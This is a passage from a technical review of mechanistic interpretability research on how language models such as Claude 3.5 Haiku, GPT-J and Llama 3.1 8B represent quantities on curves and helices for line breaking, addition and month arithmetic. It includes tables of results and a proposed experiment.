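The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is even further from the theory's starting point. When a line reaches 42 characters, the text doesn't contain the number 42, so no word's neighbours could place the count between 41 and 43. Karkada and colleagues' proofs concern words, though they include Haiku's rippled curve among the shapes their theory explains.

Part of the mathematics carries over, because similarities that depend only on distance produce ripples whether they come from word counts or from a model having to treat a count of 41 characters almost the same as a count of 42. So we can't tell from the ripples which of these produced a curve.

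## Which calculations need more than one dimension?

Some calculations are hard to do with quantities stored along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a second reason why Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the character count on a curve, the first being that a line would need long vectors. To predict a line break, Haiku has to compare the character count with the width of the earlier lines, which it does in its attention heads.

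### Comparing a count of 42 with a width of 50

An attention head computes a query vector from the current token's activation and a key vector from each earlier token's activation. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more the head attends to that key's token. The head computes these vectors with linear maps, so it can transform the count before taking the dot product.

If the model stores both the character count and the line width as lengths along a single direction, a linear map can only stretch those lengths, and adding a constant can only shift them. The dot product of the two is the count times the width. This product is 2,100 for a count of 42 and a width of 50, which leaves 8 characters. It is also 2,100 for a count of 35 and a width of 60, which leaves 25 characters, and for a count of 21 and a width of 100, which leaves 79. The product keeps rising as the count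 grows, so no particular value means the line is nearly full.

If the numbers sit on a circle instead, 2.4 degrees apart, then 42 is at 100.8 degrees and 50 is at 120. Rotating the circle by 19.2 degrees, which is also a linear map, moves every number forward by 8, so 42 goes to 50 and 92 goes to 100. Stretching a line enough to take 42 to 50 would take 92 to about 110. The dot product of the rotated character count and the line width is largest when exactly 8 characters remain.

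The table shows the dot product for a width of 50. The last column uses the earlier curve that goes once round one circle and five times round another. All the vectors on the circles have length 1.

| Character count | Characters remaining | Line | Circle, moved forward by 8 | Two circles, moved forward by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 24 | 1,300 | 0.78 | −0.10 |
| 34 | 16 | 1,700 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
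| 42 | 8 | 2,100 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

The extra dimensions make the peak sharper, so the head can tell more precisely when 8 characters remain.

A straight line can do better than this if it doesn't pass through the origin, an option that Gurnee and colleagues don't discuss. If the query is (count, 1) and the key is (1, −width), their dot product is the count minus the width. This is −8 for a count of 42 and a width of 50, and also for a count of 92 and a width of 100. A head could therefore detect the end of a line of text by applying a threshold to the dot product.

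However, this score has no peak, because the dot product of a fixed vector with a point moving along a straight line changes at a constant rate. This is a problem when lines differ in length. Suppose most lines are 50 characters long, but one paragraph ended with a line of 12. At a count of 42, the count minus the line length is −8 for a full line and 30 for the short one, so the head would attend mostly to the short line's newline. A head whose score peaked at 8 characters remaining would favour the full lines.

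Rescaling the activation bends a line that doesn't pass through the origin into an arc, and a dot product on an arc can have a peak. But the arc covers less than half a circle, so the peak is broad over much of the range. Matching numbers precisely across a wide range still needs a curve.

### How Haiku detects the end of a line

In Haiku, the count is in the activation at the current token, and the width is in the activations at earlier newlines. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each width from 1 to 150, as they had for the counts, and compared the two sets of probe vectors. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the count equals the width, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25.

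They then passed both sets of vectors through the query and key weights of a head that helps detect the end of the line. The highest similarity rose to almost 1 and now occurred where the count was slightly below the width. The head rotates the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so it attends to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the line's width. The similarity also oscillates on either side of the peak, which indicates that the head is comparing curves. A random head in the same layer showed almost no pattern.

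A single peak doesn't show which side of it the count is on. Haiku therefore combines several of these boundary heads, usually in sets of about three. Each head in a set rotates the curve by a different amount, so their overlapping peaks cover the possible numbers of characters remaining.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

Haiku's last step is to compare the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. By about 90 percent of the way through the model, both numbers are in the same activation, so a later layer can combine them in one weighted sum. If they lie along different directions, that sum can be

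characters remaining − length of the next word

and the model should break the line when the result is negative. With 8 characters remaining, " aluminum" needs 9, which gives −1 and a newline. The word " tin" needs 4, which gives 4, so the line continues. Geometrically, a flat boundary separates the two cases.

Gurnee and colleagues found this arrangement in Haiku for values from 1 to 15. The two numbers lie in perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. On real text, a flat boundary derived from the average activations predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a place where a newline comes next above one where it doesn't 91 percent of the time. Some errors occur because the boundary uses only three dimensions, and others because Haiku can't always predict the next word.

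The model therefore uses a strongly curved encoding to match two numbers and a much flatter one to compare them, although the smaller range could also explain why the second is flatter.

### Is a line enough for ranking dates and sizes?

A model needs only a difference and a threshold to decide which of two people was born first, or whether a town has more than a million inhabitants. A straight line is enough for both tasks, but so is a helix, so these comparisons don't favour a line over a helix.

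Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compare the positions of cities, and it learned coordinates that a linear probe could read almost perfectly. This is some evidence that comparison can produce straight directions. Nobody has run an equivalent test on dates or sizes in a large language model, where it would be difficult to isolate one use of a quantity. A model that only had to rank people by year of birth could keep the years on a line, but working out someone's age also requires exact subtraction.

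In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) tested whether the way a model uses a quantity affects the shape of its representation. He trained small transformers on facts calculated from the coordinates of 5,075 cities. He gave the models only an ID number for each city, never its coordinates. Each model learned one task, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three.

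Models trained on the same map represented it in different shapes depending on the task. Those trained on distances arranged the cities in thread-like structures, those trained on angles arranged them on a two-dimensional surface, and those trained on compass directions formed separate clusters. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates from most of these models, so a probe alone would have missed the differences. Shapes also varied considerably between training runs on the same task.

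When Park trained models on two or three tasks, their representations became more alike, even when the models had no tasks in common. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the leading principal components showed a recognisable world map. This result suggests that having to answer many kinds of questions about places might push a language model's representations of latitude and longitude towards plain map coordinates. Park leaves open why training on more tasks has this effect.

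### Adding numbers on a helix

Addition is easy on a straight line, because adding the vectors for 38 and 25 gives the vector for 63. Yet Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models add by using the circles in their number helices, a method called the Clock algorithm. To add two numbers on a circle, a model adds their angles:

- On the circle of period 10, 38 is at 288 degrees and 25 is at 180. The total is 468 degrees, which is the same as 108, the position of 3. The last digit is therefore 3.
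- On the circle of period 100, 38 is at 136.8 degrees and 25 is at 90. The total is 226.8 degrees, the position of 63.

Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. A weighted sum can't compute these products, so the model needs its MLPs.

Using more than one dimension probably makes calculations more accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The fit had an R² of 0.997, but adding numbers along the line gave the right answer for less than 20 percent of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 percent right. An R² of 0.997 here means a typical error of about 1.6 in each number. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum of two numbers is within half a unit of the right answer only about 18 percent of the time, which is close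 to the observed result. On the circle of period 10, the model only has to distinguish ten positions.

To test whether models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number. They replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right number, and measured how much the model's raw score for the right answer rose. They compared the helix with three other substitutes: the first nine principal components of the real activation, the circles without the straight component, and a polynomial, which bends but doesn't repeat. The table gives the largest rise from each substitute at any layer, as a percentage of the largest rise from the real activation. A figure above 100 means the substitute raised the score more than the real activation did.

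| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 90% | 102% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

For addition and subtraction, the circles account for most of the effect, and the polynomial does less than half as well. For division by 5, which depends mainly on a number's size, the polynomial does as well as the helix. The model therefore seems to use different parts of the same representation for different calculations. The helix doesn't capture everything, since the principal components beat it on three of the six tasks.

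Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by 10 more than 70 percent of the time, as we would expect if the model computes the last digit separately. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the evidence for the Clock algorithm was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

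Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found that GPT-2 XL similarly uses slow waves to approximate the size of a sum and fast waves, with periods of about 10 or less, to pick out the exact number. They fine-tuned the model to add numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.74 percent accuracy, and then filtered slow or fast waves out of its layers' outputs. Accuracy fell to 6 percent without the slow waves and to 27 percent without the fast ones. Filtering the slow waves out of the MLPs alone caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, usually with the right last digit, while filtering the fast waves out of attention alone caused errors smaller than 6.

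### Adding months without the circle of months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in any addition problem, and then converts 14 to February. A model that stores the months on a circle could instead get the answer by rotating August halfway round.

The activation at the word "August" contains the circle of months. At the last token, where the model works out the answer, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, although the answer begins to emerge at layer 18. Around layer 18, they copied the relevant part of the activation from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60 percent of cases, the model then gave the sum they predicted, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never answered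 with a month. The copied activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September and would share a point on a circle of twelve.

The sums lie on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP, do most of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. When Feucht and colleagues switched these neurons off, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead lowered it only to 86 percent.

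Engels and colleagues had shown that moving an early activation around the circle changes the answer in Llama 3 8B. The two findings are compatible if the model uses the circle to identify the month in the question, then converts that month to a number before adding. But finding a circle doesn't show that a model calculates by rotating it, even when rotation would seem to suit the calculation. Cleaner circles may not improve the answers much either. Todd and colleagues copied a fine-tuned model's cleaner number circles into Llama, which raised its accuracy on month questions only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent.

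### Does the calculation create the shape?

A model may curve an encoding because a calculation needs the curve, or it may learn to calculate with a shape the encoding already has. For numbers, much of the shape seems to come from ordinary text. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model examined, and even in a list of how often each number appears in text.

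These waves aren't always useful. Fu and colleagues trained several small models on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, had stronger period-10 waves but scored about 0, because other variation in the embeddings obscured them. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from another text, the transformer's score fell to 29. The usable structure therefore comes largely from the words around each number.

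A model can then use this structure to add. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition alone, starting from random weights, it reached 94.44 percent accuracy and developed no such waves. The much smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95 percent, but 100 percent when it was given number embeddings from a model trained on ordinary text.

But addition can also create circles if the calculation wraps round. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, which the models read in blocks of three. The last blocks of two numbers might be 734 and 512, which add up to 1,246, so the model has to wrap round to 246 and carry the 1. These models consistently learned periods of 2, 5 and 10. When every sum fitted in one block, nothing wrapped round, and the structure varied with the random starting weights and the training method. That probably explains why Zhou and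 colleagues saw no waves, since their sums also fitted in single tokens. The periods also depend on the number base, since models that added in base 15 learned periods of 3, 5 and 15.

Haiku's curve for character count can't have come from the words around numbers in text, so learning to predict line breaks probably shaped it. But predicting line breaks requires both fine resolution and matching the count to the line width, both of which favour a curve. The small transformer that Chaudhari trained still learned an ordered curve for the count, even though it saw only one line width and so had no varying width to match. Training the same network on text with many line widths would show whether matching adds further bends.

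## How well do the explanations predict what models do?

Researchers proposed most of these explanations after seeing the curves, so a good fit to those curves is weak support. A better test is to change one factor, hold the others fixed and check whether the shape of the encoding changes as predicted.

### What each explanation predicts

| Change, with everything else fixed | Predicted effect | Closest test so far |
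|---|---|---|
| Wider range | More bends, in more dimensions | Different counts in Haiku, which also differ in layer and use |
| Finer resolution | Narrower peaks of similarity and stronger ringing | The first four layers of Haiku |
| More available dimensions | More ripples, or separate perpendicular directions if nothing rewards similar neighbours | Simulations and toy networks |
| Word associations that fade faster with distance | Stronger ripples | Word embeddings without the associations between months, and small models trained on shuffled numbers |
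| A task that requires matching values instead of ranking them | A curve instead of a line | Small transformers trained on city coordinates |

According to the argument from vector length, the shape of an encoding depends only on the range divided by the resolution. A model that had to cover twice the range with half the precision should therefore keep the same shape. If the shape comes from word statistics instead, precision shouldn't matter.

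None of these tests changed only one factor in a large language model. Analysing a shorter stretch of an existing encoding cannot replace changing the range of values the model encodes. Karkada and colleagues note that their curve for years looks much the same whichever first and last years they choose, but they analysed the same model each time.

### Sharper counts in later layers

The early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest to a case where only the resolution changes. The character count ranges from 1 to 150 throughout, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the similarity peaks narrow and the ringing grows from layer 0 to layer 3, as the resolution account predicts.

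However, more attention heads have contributed to the count by each later layer, and extra heads can add dimensions, which would also allow narrower peaks. Counting how many principal components hold 95 percent of the variance after each layer could separate the two causes. If that number stays the same while the ringing grows, extra dimensions can't be the reason. Even then, the result would show only that a more precise count comes with more ringing, not that a need for precision made the model bend the encoding.

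### The counting curve in open models

T-Tech looked for Haiku's curve in open models from five families. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, checked whether the models predicted the newlines, and trained a linear probe for the character count at each layer. The table shows the probe's results at each model's best layer, with R² converted into a typical error for evenly spread counts.

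| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | R² of the linear probe | Typical error, characters | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 16 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 17 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.791 | 20 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 22 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 23 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (whole family) | 0.491 | 31 | 98% |
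| GPT-2 | 12–20% (whole family) | 0.363 | 35 | 79% |

Size alone doesn't determine whether a model can do the task. The largest GPT-2 predicted only 19.7 percent of the newlines, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia 410M, and T-Tech suspects that the training text explains the difference. The probe's score doesn't reliably predict performance either. The probe for Pythia 160M has a slightly higher R² than the one for Pythia 410M, but the model predicts little more than half as many newlines.

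In Haiku, a probe reached an R² of 0.985 after the second layer, and the averages needed six components to capture 95 percent of the variance. The open models' best layers all came later, and their errors were at least three times as large. Three components captured about 95 percent of the variance in every open model except GPT-2. The argument from distinguishable steps predicts this difference. Based on the probe's error, Haiku has about 28 distinguishable steps and each open model has fewer than 10. Bends in the curve add to a linear probe's error, so they lower these estimates.

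With fewer than ten steps, a straight line would need only short vectors, yet the open models' averages still follow a curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, the averages turn in the same direction at 99 percent of the steps from one count to the next. The argument is therefore better at predicting how many dimensions the curve fills than at explaining why there is a curve.

T-Tech also found that the averages complete a turn in about 155 characters in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, close to the 150-character line width. The models might adjust the curve to the width, but PCA could produce the match by itself, because the two slowest waves on any ordered curve together make most of a turn over whatever range a researcher analyses. GPT-2 has a similar period, 177 characters, even though it can hardly do the task. Todd and colleagues extended the analysis of Llama to 300 characters and found no second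 turn, though they had chosen the dimensions using 150-character lines.

An earlier draft by Sinii (2026), *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, plots the curve for Llama 3.1 8B but is unfinished and states no results. Sinii also co-wrote the T-Tech study, so the two are not independent replications. Todd and colleagues separately confirmed the finding for Llama. They also found that layer 5 was best, with an R² of 0.86 and 96.8 percent of the variance in three components.

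*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* extends the search to bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers, in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. Quantities that a model can work out from the current token had one-dimensional curves, while those it has to gather from several positions or from the meaning of the text had higher-dimensional or disordered representations. Range and resolution don't predict this division. Haiku's character count is an exception, because the model has to add up token lengths across a whole line. For indentation, attention heads twisted the curve 4 to 10 times more strongly in Qwen than in the Gemma models, so the task alone doesn't determine how a model uses the geometry.

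### Training Llama's count onto a helix

Todd and colleagues intervened more directly, by changing the geometry and measuring whether the model then broke lines better. They wrapped web documents at widths of up to 300 characters and recorded how far from the limit Llama 3.1 8B placed its first newline, allowing for the length of the next word. The average error was 13.5 characters. They then trained the model as follows:

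1. At layer 5, they fitted three linear probes: one for the character count, and two for the cosine and sine of an angle that makes a full turn every 155 characters. The three readings give each token a position in three dimensions.
2. They found the average position for each count and aligned an ideal helix with these averages as closely as possible.
3. They added a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights, to layers 0 to 5 and left the original weights unchanged.
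4. They trained the adapter to move each average to its place on the helix and to halve the scatter around it.

This training never rewarded the model for predicting a newline. The comparison was an identical adapter trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next token. Both adapters were trained only on widths of up to 150 characters.

| | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training on the helix |
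|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the ideal helix (R²), counts of 20 to 150 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Fit to the ideal helix (R²), counts of 20 to 300 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Average line-breaking error, characters | 13.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 |

Training on geometry alone removed almost half of the error, which is good evidence that the representation of the count limits how well Llama breaks lines. When the geometry-trained model had at least five earlier lines to learn the width from, its error was within about 0.4 characters of the error after ordinary fine-tuning. But a better helix doesn't always mean better line breaking, since ordinary fine-tuning produced the lowest error while barely improving the helix fit.

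### Does the target have to be a helix?

If the helix is what helps, other targets should do much worse. Todd and colleagues tried several:

| Training target at layer 5 | Average error, characters |
|---|---|
| Ideal helix in the three probe coordinates | 7.3 |
| The exact count, as read by the count probe | 7.9 |
| The circle without the count coordinate | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line, along the count probe | 8.4 |
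| Llama's own averages in the probe coordinates, scaled up | 9.0 |
| Ideal helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix in the top three principal components | 13.2 |
| No training | 13.5 |

The evenly spaced line achieved 82 percent of the helix's improvement, and training the probe to read the exact count achieved 90 percent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a more accurate count, whether or not the target is curved. Part of the gap between the line and the helix may come from tuning, because the line used settings chosen for the helix.

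Both straight targets control only the reading along one direction, so the average activations can still curve in every other direction. The experiment therefore never compares a fully straight encoding with a curved one, and these results don't show that a straight encoding could be enough for Llama.

The original model depends most on coordinates other than the ones Todd and colleagues trained. Removing the top three principal components of the averages raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing the three probe coordinates had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. When they copied the trained model's probe coordinates into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 5 recovered 68 percent of the improvement, so training on the helix must have improved the activations in many other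 directions as well.

The same thing happened with questions such as which month comes four months after June. Training the model to represent the two numbers in each question on ideal circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 percent, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning (71.9). Copying these circles into the original model barely helped, but copying the 16 directions in which it differed most from the trained model brought its accuracy to 68.9 percent. These directions mainly encoded the sum of the two numbers, which the trained model computed more cleanly because its inputs were cleaner, and stored outside the circles.

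A straight target did relatively worse on months than on line breaking. Its accuracy on months was 60.5 percent, a gain about two-thirds as large as the circles' gain, which is some evidence that circles help addition more than character counting. But training only the period-2 component, which separates odd numbers from even ones, reached 63 percent. That component can't identify a month, so a target can improve accuracy without containing the information the answer needs. The scores are also the best from many settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings on separate validation questions, the circles and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 62.8 percent.

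### Other causes of bends and ripples

Shared digits can produce a pattern that looks like ringing. Gemma 2 2B reads years digit by digit, so the similarity between two years falls as they get further apart and rises again when they are a century apart, even without a shortage of dimensions. Repeats caused by shared digits are always exactly 10 or 100 years apart, whereas the spacing of true ringing depends on how sharp the peaks are and how many dimensions the curve fills. Replacing the dates with names of events would remove the shared digits.

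The effect of range is hard to isolate because a wider range usually includes values that are rarer in the training data. Llama made most of its mistakes on wide lines and large month offsets, and Todd and colleagues suggest that training text distorts the geometry most for values it rarely contains. Haiku's features also cover wider ranges at higher counts, which may be because noise builds up along the line or because Haiku saw fewer long lines in training.

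Karkada and colleagues prompted Gemma with only one sentence frame for each quantity. This keeps out unrelated variation, but the shape they found may be specific to that frame.

Averaging over many contexts solves this problem but can mix the effects of character count and line width. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations over lines wrapped at 15 to 150 characters. A count of 10 occurs at every width, but a count of 140 occurs only at the three widest. If each width covers the same amount of text, the average line width is about 56 characters for tokens with a count of 10 and 145 for tokens with a count of 140. Some of Haiku's counting features also respond to line width, so part of the curve may reflect width instead of count.

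T-Tech avoided this by using only 150-character lines. But then the count and the number of characters remaining always add up to 150, so a curve for one is also a curve for the other. Averaging separately for each combination of count and line width, then comparing the curves at different widths, would address both problems.

### An experiment to separate range from precision

A researcher could test the effects of range and precision by training small language models from scratch on ordinary prose with artificial line breaks. A model the size of Pythia 410M should be large enough. Each document would have its own line width, between 15 characters and a maximum that sets the range. Any character count could then be close to a document's line width, so the model would need the same precision throughout the range.

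To vary the precision the model needs, the researcher would shift the limit of each line by a random amount. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 1 character, a counting error of 4 characters makes the position of the break about four times as uncertain. If they have a standard deviation of 4, the same error makes it only 1.4 times as uncertain, so the model gains much less from counting precisely. Three ranges and three sizes of shift give nine models, with roughly these numbers of useful steps:

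| Maximum line width | Shift of 1 character | Shift of 2 characters | Shift of 4 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 80 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 160 | 160 | 80 | 40 |

If the number of steps determines the shape, the three models with 40 steps should have equally bent encodings, even though their ranges differ by a factor of four. If only the range matters, the encodings should look alike within each row, and if only precision matters, within each column. If all nine look alike, the curve probably comes from something the models share, such as having to match the count to the line width or having the same number of attention heads. Retraining some of them with half as many heads would test whether the number of heads is responsible.

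The comparison would need several controls:

- Every model should see the same number of line breaks in training, because text with longer lines contains fewer of them.
- Each combination needs several training runs, since the shapes in Park's small transformers varied considerably from run to run.
- The researcher should measure how precisely each model actually counts, in case it is more or less precise than the task requires.
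- Steering along a straight path and along the curve, in an early layer, would show whether the bends affect the model's predictions.

This experiment can't test the explanation from word statistics, because no word in the text names the character count. A researcher could test it by inventing a hundred names for dates and adding them to the training text in two versions. The association between two dates would fall off exponentially with the time between them in one version and follow a bell curve in the other. The questions about the dates would be the same in both. If the correlation length equals the range, the explanation from word statistics predicts that the first principal component will hold about 52 percent of the variance in the exponential version and 91 percent in the bell-curve version. If the required resolution determines the shape, the two versions should give the same result.
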